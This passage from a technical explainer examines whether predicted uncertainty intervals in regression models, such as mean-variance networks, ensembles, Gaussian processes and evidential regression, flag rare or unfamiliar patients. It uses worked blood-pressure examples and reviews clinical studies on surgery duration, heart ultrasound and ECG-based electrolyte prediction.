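log σ = 1.5 + 0.015 × age

Between 40 and 80, both formulas match the truth. The hospital then uses the model for patients of any age.

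| Age | Training patients near this age | Predicted mean (mmHg) | σ (mmHg) | Width of 90% interval (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 110 | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| 40 | Yes | 120 | 8.2 | 26.9 |
| 60 | Yes | 130 | 11.0 | 36.3 |
| 80 | Yes | 140 | 14.9 | 49.0 |
| 100 | None | 150 | 20.1 | 66.1 |

The 20-year-old has the narrowest interval in the table, although the nearest training patient is twenty years older. The 100-year-old is just as far from the training data and has the widest interval, because the width follows the trend in the noise. A developer would conclude that width detects unfamiliar ages after testing the model only on very old patients, and the opposite after testing it only on young adults. The 20-year-old's narrow interval might be correct if pressure is steadier in young adults, but no patient in the data supports it.

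### Why the architecture decides

The NLL has one term per training patient, and σ at age 20 appears in none of them. Its value depends on how the model's formula connects age 20 to ages 40 and above, and a neural network can make that connection in many ways. Many networks build their functions from hinges, units whose output is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Adding one hinge to the variance gives

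log σ = 1.5 + 0.015 × age + k × max(0, 40 − age)

The hinge is zero for everyone aged 40 or over, which includes all 1,000 training patients. Changing k therefore changes neither their σ nor the loss.

| k | σ at age 60 | σ at age 20 | Width of 90% interval at age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.015 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 26.9 |
| 0.05 | 11.0 | 16.4 | 54.1 |

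The gradient with respect to k is zero, so training on the loss alone leaves k at its random starting value. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which pulls k towards zero and returns σ to 6.0. Hinges in a real network rarely lie completely outside the data, but the training patients constrain the variance at age 20 just as loosely.

Detlefsen and colleagues showed this on simulated data with inputs between 0 and 10 and noise that grew with the input. A standard mean-variance network fitted the mean almost perfectly within that range. Outside it, the network predicted the mean poorly, and the predicted variance did not rise to reflect that. The predicted uncertainty settled at an arbitrary constant outside the data in another simulation, from *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022).

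### Adding model uncertainty to a straight line

The predicted mean is itself an estimate, with a variance V that the intervals above leave out. For a straight line and constant noise, textbooks give

V = σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx]

Here n is the number of training patients, x̄ is their average age, and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between their ages and that average. The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further a patient is from the average age.

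With the patients spread evenly, x̄ is 60 and Sxx is about 133,000. At age 20 the bracket is 1/1,000 + 40²/133,000, or about 0.013, so model uncertainty adds 1.3% to the variance. The next table uses σ = 11 at every age.

| Age | V as a share of σ² | √V (mmHg) | Width of 90% interval (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.35 | 36.2 |
| 40 or 80 | 0.4% | 0.70 | 36.3 |
| 20 or 100 | 1.3% | 1.25 | 36.4 |

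√V is more than three times as large at age 20 as at age 60, so it would rank these patients correctly by distance from the data. But this difference adds only 0.2 mmHg to the total width. If the noise is smaller in younger patients, as in the first table, adding V raises σ at age 20 only from 6.0 to about 6.2. A developer who wants to flag unfamiliar ages therefore has to report V separately from the noise.

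With 20 training patients instead of 1,000, the bracket at age 20 would be about 0.65 and the interval 46.5 mmHg wide. The other 980 patients reduce the stated model uncertainty at age 20 even though none of them is under 40.

### When the straight line is wrong

The formula for V describes how much the line would move if the hospital drew another 1,000 patients of the same ages. It assumes that a straight line is the right shape. Suppose average pressure is actually flat at 120 mmHg below age 40. The model's prediction of 110 for a 20-year-old is then 10 mmHg too low, an error eight times √V. With 100,000 patients, √V would fall to 0.13, but the error would still be 10.

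Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, split a linear model's error into parts due to noise in the outcomes, the model's wrong shape and the penalty on large weights. If the true curve bends within the range of the data, different samples of patients give different lines, so the wrong shape has some effect on V's more general forms. Here the bend begins at the edge of that range, so it would never show up in new samples from the same ages.

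The variance formula has the same weakness. If log σ is a straight line, a 95% confidence interval for σ at age 20 runs from about 5.2 to 7.1. But the hinge with k = 0.05 gives a σ of 16.4 at that age, and it fits every training patient as well as the straight line does.

One way to account for a model having the wrong shape is to measure how far its prediction lies from each true mean that remains plausible. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) define model uncertainty this way in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. With squared errors, it is the variance of the plausible means plus the squared gap between their average and the model's prediction. If true means of 110 and 120 mmHg are equally plausible at age 20, their variance is 25. Their average is 115, which is 5 above a prediction of 110, so the squared gap adds another 25. The square root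 of the total is 7.1 mmHg, compared with 1.25 mmHg from the textbook formula.

It is hard to know which means are plausible. Wizgall and colleagues addressed this by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes from known distributions over functions. They tested 17 methods, and for every one, the estimated model uncertainty followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full quantity, so the methods tended to miss the gap.

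### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The blood pressure mean can have a hinge as well, j × max(0, 40 − age), and the training data say as little about j as about k. Networks with j = 0, 0.5 and 1 agree on every training patient but predict 110, 120 and 130 mmHg at age 20. Their disagreement serves as an estimate of model uncertainty:

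total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

If all three predict σ = 10, the first term is 100 and the second is (10² + 0² + 10²)/3 = 66.7. The total σ is √166.7, or 12.9, which gives a 90% interval 42.5 mmHg wide.

That calculation is generous, because the three networks may also extrapolate the noise downwards. If each predicts σ = 6.0 mmHg, the total standard deviation is 10.2 mmHg and the interval is 33.4 mmHg wide, still narrower than the 36.3 mmHg at age 60. Unlike the total width, the disagreement alone identifies the unfamiliar patient, because its standard deviation is 8.2 mmHg at age 20 and zero at age 60.

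*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) uses the same formula for a network with randomly varying weights, but avoids the problem by holding the noise constant in its experiments, so that only disagreement can change the width. With the noise fixed at 11, the three blood pressure models would give a total σ of 13.7 at age 20 and 11.0 at age 60. However, a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old would get the same width, even though the older patient's noise is almost twice as large.

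Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs per image in the 2017 experiment where noise variance fell and model uncertainty rose on unfamiliar indoor scenes. They had only 400 training images, and model uncertainty was almost six times the noise variance even on familiar scenes. Total width could therefore respond to unfamiliar images, unlike in the linear regression with 1,000 patients. Model uncertainty fell by about two-thirds as the training set grew from a quarter of its full size to all of it, while noise variance barely changed.

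When Kendall and Gal trained a network to label road scenes and applied it to indoor scenes, its measure of noise rose from 0.111 to 0.264. This does not fully fit their conclusion that noise variance does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. Model uncertainty rose far more, from 1.36 to 11.8 on a different scale. They gave no depth errors for the indoor scenes, so we can't tell whether the rise in model uncertainty matched the rise in error.

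Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*. They trained a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, to estimate the brightness of a spot in 10,000 artificial images, half of which had no spot. Predicted noise was highest for faint or absent spots, which are hard to tell from the background. Model uncertainty was low for those images because the training set contained thousands like them. It was higher for clear spots of moderate size, which looked different depending on their position. The two estimates separated difficult images from poorly represented ones, although Ancell and colleagues acknowledge criticism that such networks are sensitive to the prior chosen for the weights.

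Ensembles fail when their members agree on a wrong answer. A strong penalty on the weights would pull all three values of j towards zero, and all three networks would predict about 110 at age 20. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show a similar failure within the range of the data. Their simulated curve is steep and almost free of noise on the left, and smooth but noisy on the right. The ensemble's members missed the steep part in much the same way, so their disagreement stayed low and the error inflated the predicted noise instead. The ensemble's total interval could still be wide, but a developer who looked only at disagreement would see no warning.

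Jiménez and colleagues add that different starting weights capture only the randomness of training, and that the choice of patients is a further source of uncertainty. Training each network on a different random resample of the patients would capture some of that uncertainty, but in the blood pressure example every resample would still contain only patients aged 40 to 80.

### Gaussian processes

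A Gaussian process treats the unknown mean curve as random and assumes that its values at nearby ages are correlated. In a common version the correlation is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance in years and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades. If s² is the variance of the curve before any data, and the curve's value at age 40 were known exactly but nothing else was, the remaining variance at a distance d from age 40 would be

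s² × (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

This variance is zero at age 40 and approaches s² at ages far from 40. With s = 15 mmHg and ℓ = 10 years, the model uncertainty at age 20 has a standard deviation of 14.9 mmHg. Combined with the extrapolated noise standard deviation of 6.0 mmHg, it gives an interval 52.8 mmHg wide, clearly wider than the interval at age 60.

With ℓ = 40 years, the standard deviation is only 7.1 mmHg and the interval is 30.6 mmHg wide, so the prediction for the 20-year-old again looks safer than the one for the 60-year-old. Patients at other ages would reduce the uncertainty further. Developers usually estimate ℓ from the training data, and a curve that is almost straight between ages 40 and 80 favours a long length scale. So the warning at age 20 depends on assuming that the curve bends no faster among the young than among the middle-aged.

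Even so, the two best of the 17 methods in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark both used Gaussian processes. They had the highest rank correlations between estimated and true model uncertainty, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across the methods. In a separate test, Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemistry of white wine and used model uncertainty to pick out red wine. They then repeated the test on red and white wines matched for distance from the training data. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance.

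| Score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Distance from the training data, without a regression model | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On the full set, plain distance worked as well as the best regression models. Once distance no longer helped, the Gaussian process fell close to chance, and the ensemble was the best regression model but still did far worse than the classifier. The matched red wines differed from white wines in their combinations of features, much as a patient under 30 on warfarin differs from other patients. A Gaussian process may therefore flag the 20-year-old but miss a patient with a rare combination of common values.

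For scans and electrocardiograms, the distance between raw inputs means little, so developers often apply the Gaussian process to features computed by a neural network. The network may give a strange scan nearly the same features as an ordinary one, a problem called feature collapse, and the Gaussian process then treats the strange scan as familiar. Spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's weights, helps keep the features of different inputs apart. In the benchmark, uncertainty estimates from a method with this constraint had a correlation of 0.65 with true model uncertainty, compared with 0.38 for a method without it, although the two also used different Gaussian-process layers. Adding the constraint to ensembles and dropout networks did not improve them.

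### Making the variance depend on distance

Detlefsen and colleagues built the return to a large variance directly into a mean-variance network. They choose a set of points to represent the training data and measure the distance δ from a new patient to the nearest one. The predicted variance becomes

(1 − w(δ)) × network's variance + w(δ) × η

The weight w rises from almost 0 at δ = 0 to 1 at large δ, and η is a variance fixed in advance. The model therefore assigns the variance η to a patient unlike anyone in the data, whatever the network outputs.

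Take η = 400, which corresponds to σ = 20, and suppose the nearest representative point to the 20-year-old is at age 40. In the formula, the setting γ alone controls how quickly w rises with distance. With γ = 2 years, w is 0.96 at age 20 and the final σ is 19.6. With γ = 4 years, w is only 0.13 and σ is 9.1, less than at age 60. Training adjusts γ, but the training patients lie near the representative points, so they provide little evidence about how fast the variance should grow twenty years away.

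On their simulated data, Detlefsen and colleagues compared the full method with a Gaussian process, an ensemble, dropout, a Bayesian network and a standard mean-variance network. They report that only their method followed the changing noise, avoided underestimating it within the data and predicted a high variance outside them. That example has one input. In a record with hundreds of fields, distance also depends on how the developer scales each field, and irrelevant fields can hide a difference that matters. Segonne and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original method, describe such designs as hard to tune.

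### Training on artificial patients

Segonne and colleagues instead add a term to the loss for inputs outside the data. They first fit the mean, then copy some of the training inputs and move each copy step by step towards regions where such inputs are rare. These pseudo-inputs have no outcomes. The extra term pushes the predicted distribution of the variance there towards one chosen in advance. Because the mean is already fixed, the extra term can't make it less accurate. Segonne and colleagues found that the mean did become less accurate in an earlier method that trained it on artificial inputs too.

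In the blood pressure example, adding artificial patients aged 35 would give k a gradient for the first time. If the target there is σ = 15, k rises to about 0.137. The same hinge then gives σ = 93 at age 20, which is implausibly large as a prediction but still works as a warning. A network with a second hinge at age 35 could reduce σ again below that age and give a narrow interval. A model with no hinge can raise σ at 35 only by changing the line that fits the training patients, which would make their intervals worse.

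In a simulation by Segonne and colleagues, pseudo-inputs close to the data were enough to produce the intended variance further out. They warn that this depends on a good estimate of where the data are dense, because a poor estimate can put pseudo-inputs in the wrong places. When records have many fields, patients can also be unusual in far more ways than a developer can cover with artificial examples.

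### Evidential regression

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) promises both kinds of uncertainty from a single run of one network, without unfamiliar examples in training. The network outputs a predicted mean and three further numbers, ν, α and β, from which it calculates

noise variance = β/(α − 1)

model uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

Model uncertainty is thus the noise variance divided by ν, which acts like the number of observations behind the predicted mean. With a noise variance of 100, model uncertainty is 50 when ν = 2 and 1 when ν = 100. An additional penalty discourages high ν and α for patients whose outcomes the network predicts badly.

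The model would flag the 20-year-old only if ν were small at age 20. But ν is a network output like σ, and the loss has no term at that age to constrain either of them.

A second problem arises even where there are many patients. For a given α, the likelihood depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 3, the pair β = 100, ν = 1 and the pair β = 190, ν = 19 both give 200, so they fit the data equally well and only the penalty distinguishes them. The first pair splits a total variance of 100 into 50 for noise and 50 for model uncertainty, and the second splits it into 95 and 5.

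In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) accept that the method has had some empirical success but call it a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) defines a reference distribution that evidential methods should reproduce to measure model uncertainty, and finds in theory and experiments that they do not.

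Jiménez and colleagues read this work as showing that evidential estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. That would be enough for a flag, which only needs to put cases in the right order. But the evidential network came last of the 17 methods at detecting red wine, with an AUROC slightly below chance, while plain distance detected it almost perfectly.

### Separating noise from model uncertainty

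For developers to read the two parts separately, the noise estimate should contain only noise. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that the fitted variance also includes the squared error of the mean. Their correction estimates the noise in each training outcome and requires those estimates to average zero within segments of the data, which removes misfit that is constant across a segment. If the noise variance is 100 and the mean is 15 mmHg too low for everyone in a segment, the correction lowers the estimate from 325 to 100. The estimate stays at 325 if the mean is 15 too low for half of those patients and 15 too high for the rest. The corrected estimate is also a poorer flag by itself, because it no longer widens the interval for some patients whom the model fits badly.

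Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, divide the work among three networks:

1. The first network learns the mean.
2. The second learns the noise from the squared errors, with the mean fixed.
3. A Bayesian network then learns a new mean and its uncertainty, with the noise fixed.

The second and third steps can alternate. Yi and Bessa's illustration shows that the first two networks alone underestimate uncertainty outside the data, and the third adds what is missing. In the blood pressure example, the noise at age 20 would still be 6.0 mmHg, so the third network's standard deviation there would have to exceed 9.2 mmHg for the total interval to be wider than at age 60.

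*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* gives a separate variance network both the patient's record and the main model's prediction. The blood pressure model predicts between 120 and 140 for its training patients, so a prediction of 110 could signal an unfamiliar case. The paper proves that there is a variance function with a part that is zero for familiar predictions and grows outside their range, but it doesn't prove that training will find that function. A patient with a rare combination of values could also still get an ordinary prediction of 130.

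Nodet and George want their estimate to help a developer decide what to do about the uncertainty. They calculate the variance of the prediction in two ways. The first assumes constant noise, so it rises mainly with distance from the training data. The second uses the actual error on each training example, so it also rises where outcomes are noisy. A high value on the first suggests collecting more data of that kind, and a high value on the second suggests better measurements or additional features. For a neural network, they treat the output as linear for small changes in the weights. The calculation therefore covers only functions close to the one the network has learned, which may not include a very different curve below age 40.

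Researchers often take a strong correlation between the estimates of noise and model uncertainty as a sign that the method has failed to separate them. Wizgall and colleagues knew the true values in their datasets, and found that noise and the spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The ensemble of networks gave estimates with a correlation of 0.36, close to the true value. For a tree-based method related to evidential regression, the correlation was 1.00, so its model uncertainty ranked inputs just as its noise estimate did. In the blood pressure example, such a method would rate the model as most certain about the 20-year-old.

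## Surgery times, heart ultrasound and electrocardiograms: width among common and rare patients

In the blood pressure example, the 20-year-old belonged to an age group with no training patients. Hospitals more often face a milder problem, in which the training data contain a few similar patients. Three clinical studies tested mean-variance networks on patients from the same population as the training data. In all three, predictions with larger predicted standard deviations tended to have larger errors. The studies give less clear evidence on whether rare patients also got larger predicted standard deviations, because these patients were either missing from the test or harder to predict for reasons other than rarity.

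### Surgery duration

*Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression* (Ng, Gabriel and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to use heteroscedastic networks on hospital records. Doctors at the health system it studied booked an operating room for the average duration of the procedure, so two operations with the same average got the same slot even if one was far less predictable.

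The records covered 107,755 operations between 2014 and 2016. Ng and colleagues removed those logged as shorter than 5 minutes or longer than 24 hours, which were probably clerical errors or cancellations. For each remaining operation, the network received the patient's age, sex, height, weight, severity of illness and chronic conditions, along with the type of anaesthesia, the procedure, the surgeon, the location and the time.

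Durations, like drug concentrations, can't be negative, so Ng and colleagues also tried the gamma distribution, which is zero below zero and has a long right tail. The network outputs a shape k and a scale Φ, and the distribution has

mean = kΦ, variance = kΦ²

With k = 4 and Φ = 30 minutes, the mean is 120 minutes, the standard deviation is 60 minutes, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from 41 to 233 minutes. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a middle 90% of 21 to 219 minutes. The third option was the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric like the normal but has a sharper peak.

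| Method | Mean absolute error (minutes) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 28.87 | 1.2385 |
| Gaussian network, constant variance | 23.90 | 1.1102 |
| Gaussian network, variable variance | 24.23 | 0.7325 |
| Laplace network, variable variance | 23.41 | 0.5034 |
| Gamma network, variable variance | 23.23 | 0.4668 |

The gamma network improved the NLL by 0.772 over current practice, so for a typical operation it assigned the actual duration a probability density about 2.2 times as high. In the table, replacing current practice with a constant-variance network accounts for 0.128 of that gain, letting the variance differ between operations for 0.378, and changing from a normal to a gamma distribution for 0.266. Almost half of the gain came from the variable width, although it made the Gaussian network's mean slightly less accurate.

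Width was useful for scheduling. If a minute of overrun costs three times as much as an idle minute, the cheapest booking is the 75th percentile of the predicted distribution, for the same reason that minimizing the pinball loss gives a quantile. That is 153 minutes for the gamma distribution above, but only 130 minutes for an operation with the same mean and a standard deviation of 15 minutes. Ng and colleagues found that the gamma network gave the best trade-off when the two costs differed, but a Laplace network with constant variance did best when they were equal.

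Ng and colleagues compared the actual durations of the 30 most common procedures. Epidural injections were the shortest and least variable. Major burn surgery and exploratory laparotomy, in which a surgeon opens the abdomen to look for the cause of a problem, were the most variable. Details of the procedure were the most informative group of inputs, and the average error rose steadily with the predicted standard deviation. The widest intervals therefore probably went to operations like burn surgery and laparotomy, which are among the hospital's most common.

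The study provides almost no evidence about rare operations, because the researchers appear to have excluded them. The original records contained 995 procedures, of which 796 occurred fewer than 100 times. That leaves 199, the number of procedures listed in the network's inputs. The surgeon counts follow the same pattern. The original records contained 368 surgeons, of whom 213 had fewer than 100 operations, and the inputs list the remaining 155.

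A hospital that used this network for a dropped procedure would still get an interval. The network receives the procedure as 199 columns, with a 1 for the operation performed and a 0 everywhere else. A procedure without a column produces 199 zeros, a pattern that no training patient had. The interval's width would depend on the patient's other inputs and on how the network happens to respond to that pattern.

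Ng and colleagues also found that removing chronic conditions from the inputs made little difference to performance. They note that a condition such as dialysis might matter greatly for the few patients who have it. An average over all test patients would hardly show this.

### Ejection fraction from heart ultrasound

Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, kept the rare patients in their dataset and predicted ejection fraction from ultrasound videos recorded at Stanford University Hospital. The dataset has 7,465 videos for training, 1,288 for validation and 1,277 for testing. Low ejection fractions, which indicate a weak heart, are underrepresented.

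They first tried Monte Carlo dropout. Over 20 runs per video, the spread of the predictions had a correlation of about zero with the error and was nearly the same for every patient. Only the network's final layer had any dropout, and a short calculation shows why that is a problem. The final layer adds up contributions a₁, a₂ and so on from the features it receives. With a dropout rate of one half, the usual implementation either removes a contribution or doubles it, so each contribution has a variance of aᵢ², and

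variance of the prediction = a₁² + a₂² + …

This sum depends on the size of the contributions and has no term for how noisy the outcome is or how many training patients had similar features. The result is therefore a fair criticism of using dropout only in the last layer, but it doesn't contradict Kendall and Gal's results.

Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues then trained a mean-variance network with β-NLL at β = 0.5, the loss that partly restores the weight of high-variance patients. The predicted mean became less accurate, as R², the share of the variation in ejection fraction that the model explained, fell from 0.803 to 0.755 and the mean absolute error rose from about 4.1 to 4.49 percentage points.

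In return, the predicted standard deviation σ had a correlation of 0.29 with the absolute error. That sounds weak, but even a perfect σ can't predict the size of each individual error. If errors are normal and σ is exactly right, the correlation is

0.80c / √(0.36 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of σ across patients divided by its average. A perfect σ that varied by a quarter of its average would have a correlation of about 0.31. The 0.29 could therefore come from a good σ that differs little between patients, or from a poor one that differs more. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues recommend using it to flag generally less reliable predictions instead of certifying individual ones.

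The raw intervals were too narrow. A range of two standard deviations on either side of the mean should contain about 95% of outcomes, but it contained 74%. Multiplying every variance by the same factor, chosen on the validation videos, raised the share to 93%.

In the result most relevant to rare patients, patients with weaker hearts tended to get wider intervals (the correlation between σ and ejection fraction was −0.39). Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues observe that these patients are both underrepresented and clinically more difficult. Either property could explain the correlation, and their analysis gives a reason to expect it even if weak hearts were common.

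Ejection fraction is 1 − V₂/V₁, where V₁ is the volume of the ventricle when full and V₂ is the volume after it contracts. If both measured volumes have a relative error with standard deviation s, and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in ejection fraction (EF) has a standard deviation of approximately

(1 − EF) × s × √(2(1 − ρ))

The first factor grows as ejection fraction falls. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues derived the formula to show why an automatic outline of the ventricle did not improve their predictions. The software's outlines had s = 13.8% and ρ = 0.52, which gives an error of 5.4 percentage points at an ejection fraction of 60% and 9.5 points at 30%.

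The argument should also apply to the training outcomes, because experts obtained them by tracing the ventricle. In an invented example where the tracings have s = 5% and ρ = 0.5, the noise in the recorded ejection fraction has a standard deviation of 2.0 points for a heart at 60% and 3.5 points for one at 30%. Adding more weak hearts to the training set would not change either number, so a well-trained network should predict wider intervals for weak hearts however many it was trained on.

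Rarity may contribute as well. In the version of the network trained only on the mean, predictions were slightly too high for weak hearts and slightly too low for strong hearts. If the β-NLL network has the same bias, its fitted variance includes the squared error from that bias. But predictions can also shift towards the average when the images are hard to read, so this bias isn't clear evidence that rarity contributes either.

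### Electrolytes from electrocardiograms

The same question arises at both ends of the outcome range in a much larger study. In *Evaluating regression and probabilistic methods for ECG-based electrolyte prediction*, von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues (2024) predicted blood concentrations of potassium, calcium, sodium and creatinine from a ten-second electrocardiogram. This was meant for places without a laboratory, such as ambulances. They used recordings from six emergency departments in the Stockholm area and matched each to a blood test taken within an hour. For potassium, this gave 290,889 recordings from 165,508 patients, with an average concentration of 3.99 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.50.

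The network learned a clear relationship only for potassium, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the blood tests, so von Bachmann and colleagues focused their study of uncertainty on potassium. They trained an ensemble of five Gaussian mean-variance networks and compared the average predicted noise, the disagreement between the networks, and a Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the final layer's weights could move without fitting the training data much worse.

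Predicted noise rose towards very low and very high potassium, where the errors were also larger. Disagreement between the networks rose there too but remained smaller than the predicted noise, as expected with so much training data. The uncertainty estimate from the Laplace approximation was the smallest and stayed almost constant. The approximation covered only the final layer, like the dropout in the ultrasound study.

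An earlier version of the study, *ECG-Based Electrolyte Prediction* (Von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues, 2022), gives more detailed results. The mean absolute error over all test recordings was 0.283 mmol/L. Keeping only the quarter with the lowest predicted noise reduced it to 0.213. Choosing the quarter by disagreement gave 0.235, and by the Laplace approximation, 0.249. Adding disagreement to the predicted noise lowered the error only slightly, from 0.213 to 0.211.

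These results support selective prediction, but they probably overstate its value to a clinician. If predicted noise is highest at extreme concentrations, removing the widest intervals leaves mostly patients with ordinary potassium. Even a model that always predicted 3.99 would have a smaller average error on those patients than on the full group. The network would also withhold predictions for many patients with dangerous levels, and an ambulance crew has no blood test to use instead. A fairer test would compare the network with that constant prediction on the same retained patients.

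The wide intervals at the extremes also don't show that the network detected rarity, because extreme potassium levels are both rare and hard to predict from the trace. Errors also increased with age because potassium varied more among older patients. A correctly fitted variance should therefore be larger for older patients, even though emergency departments see many of them and the average patient here was 61.

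The calcium predictions show how interval width can fail to flag a rare patient. The network mostly predicted the average concentration for everyone, which suggests that it found little information about calcium in the electrocardiogram. The average was 2.29 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A model that finds no such information can do no better than give every patient roughly the same 90% interval, from 2.08 to 2.50. Every patient below 2.0, the study's threshold for low calcium, would then fall outside their interval, and their intervals would be no wider than anyone else's.

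Von Bachmann and colleagues also damaged the test recordings by adding noise or masking part of the trace. The table gives all values for potassium. The uncertainty figures appear to be standard deviations in mmol/L, since 0.389 squared is 0.151, close to the mean squared error of 0.152 for a network trained only to predict the mean.

| Test recordings | Mean absolute error | Predicted noise | Disagreement between networks |
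|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| Some noise added | 0.330 | 0.399 | 0.149 |
| Heavy noise added | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.184 |
| 25% masked | 0.300 | 0.386 | 0.091 |
| 50% masked | 0.311 | 0.388 | 0.070 |
| 75% masked | 0.334 | 0.385 | 0.047 |

Added noise raised predicted noise and disagreement between the networks, although both varied considerably between training runs. Masking three-quarters of the trace raised the error by a tenth, but predicted noise did not change and disagreement fell by more than half. This may be because the networks had little signal to interpret and all fell back on similar predictions near the average. Low disagreement can therefore make an ensemble appear most certain about the recordings that contain the least information.

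The estimates were also poorly calibrated, even on undamaged recordings. Predicted noise variance had a correlation of only 0.225 with the squared error, and combining the variance with disagreement raised the correlation to 0.255. Von Bachmann and colleagues warn that confident but wrong predictions could give clinicians a false sense of trust.

### Calibrated intervals and small groups

Calibration can correct intervals that are too narrow on average, but the method affects which patients benefit. In *Clinical Measurements with Calibrated Instance-Dependent Confidence Interval*, Nizhar, Frenkel and Goldberger (2025) used several medical imaging datasets to compare multiplying a Gaussian model's intervals by a conformal factor with conformalised quantile regression, which applies an additive correction. They found that scaling the Gaussian variance was the most effective way to get small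 intervals with guaranteed coverage.

Intervals that are narrow on average may not suit rare patients. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 patients have a noise standard deviation of 5, and the other 100 have one of 20. Both models start with intervals half as wide as they should be, and conformal correction then widens them enough to reach 90% coverage overall.

| Correction | Width, common patients | Width, rare patients | Average width | Coverage, common | Coverage, rare |
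|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every width | 16.4 | 65.8 | 21.4 | 90% | 90% |
| Add the same amount | 17.6 | 42.3 | 20.1 | 92% | 71% |

The additive correction has the smaller average width because it leaves the rare patients' intervals too narrow. Someone who judged the methods only by average width and overall coverage would choose it. The example favours the multiplicative correction because the initial error was a factor of two in both groups.

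Some conformal methods aim for coverage within groups. For example, *Conformal Coronary Calcification Volume Estimation with Conditional Coverage via Histogram Clustering* (Jaubert, 2025) uses clusters of cases to calibrate intervals for coronary calcium scores from CT scans. Patients of a very rare kind may still be too few to have their own cluster.

### Training on rare outcomes

Researchers in imbalanced regression study how accurately models predict rare outcomes. They usually divide the range of outcomes into bins and report errors separately for bins with many and few training examples. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to estimating age from photographs, depth from images, and the activity of protein variants. None of these tasks is clinical, but they give some evidence of how much of the error on rare cases comes from rarity itself.

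Zhou and colleagues argue that the unequal weighting of errors in ordinary NLL training is especially harmful for rare outcomes. Once σ² has grown to match the squared error e², the gradient on the mean has size 1/|e|, so an error of 5 years produces a gradient of 0.2, while an error of 20 years produces a gradient of only 0.05.

Their method, DUO, reverses the weighting. It multiplies the squared error by

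1 + w(y) × σ(x)

where w(y) is larger for outcomes in rare bins. A high predicted σ now strengthens the correction. DUO fits the variance to the squared error separately, without letting that fit change the predicted mean. A further term in the loss keeps examples with very different outcomes apart in the network's internal representation.

On AgeDB, a dataset of face photographs, Zhou and colleagues compared DUO with a network trained on plain squared error. For ages with fewer than 20 training examples, the mean absolute error fell from 13.4 to 9.9 years. For ages with more than 100, it rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0. The gap in error between rare and common ages shrank from 6.6 years to 2.9 without any new photographs.

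Better training could therefore have removed more than half of the original gap. The rest could come from having so few examples or from ages that are harder to judge from a face, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also doesn't measure how much harm the NLL did, because the comparison network used squared error.

Better training on rare cases may also make the width worse at flagging them, as the faithful method did for isolated points. In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, a clear photograph of an 80-year-old gets σ ≈ 10 years, while one of a person of a common age gets σ ≈ 2 years. Their main experiments measure the accuracy of the predicted ages, not whether σ separates rare ages from common ones.

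### Separating rarity from difficulty

The clinical studies support using width to rank patients by likely error, at least within the population the training data came from. They do not show that width identifies types of patients that are rare in that data. Ng and colleagues' data apparently contained no rare operations, and in the other two studies the patients with rare outcomes were also harder to predict. A rare patient whose outcome is easy to predict may well get a narrow interval.

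To separate the two explanations, a researcher could make an easy group rare. In the ultrasound data, this might be a group of 1,000 training patients with clear images and normal hearts, whom the network already predicts accurately. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Train the network on all patients and record σ and the error for test patients in the group.
2. Remove 90% of the group's training patients at random, then 99%, and retrain each time from several random starting points. Keep the test patients the same.
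3. For comparison, remove equal numbers of training patients from outside the group and retrain.
4. Compare the group's σ with that of the other test patients in each version.

The last step uses a comparison because a smaller training set can shift every predicted variance. The noise in the group's outcomes stays the same, so any relative change in σ must come from the number of similar patients in training.

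| Group's error after thinning | Group's relative width | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Width responds to rarity, at least when rarity causes errors |
| Rises | Stays the same or falls | Width misses the rare patients, and their intervals are too narrow |
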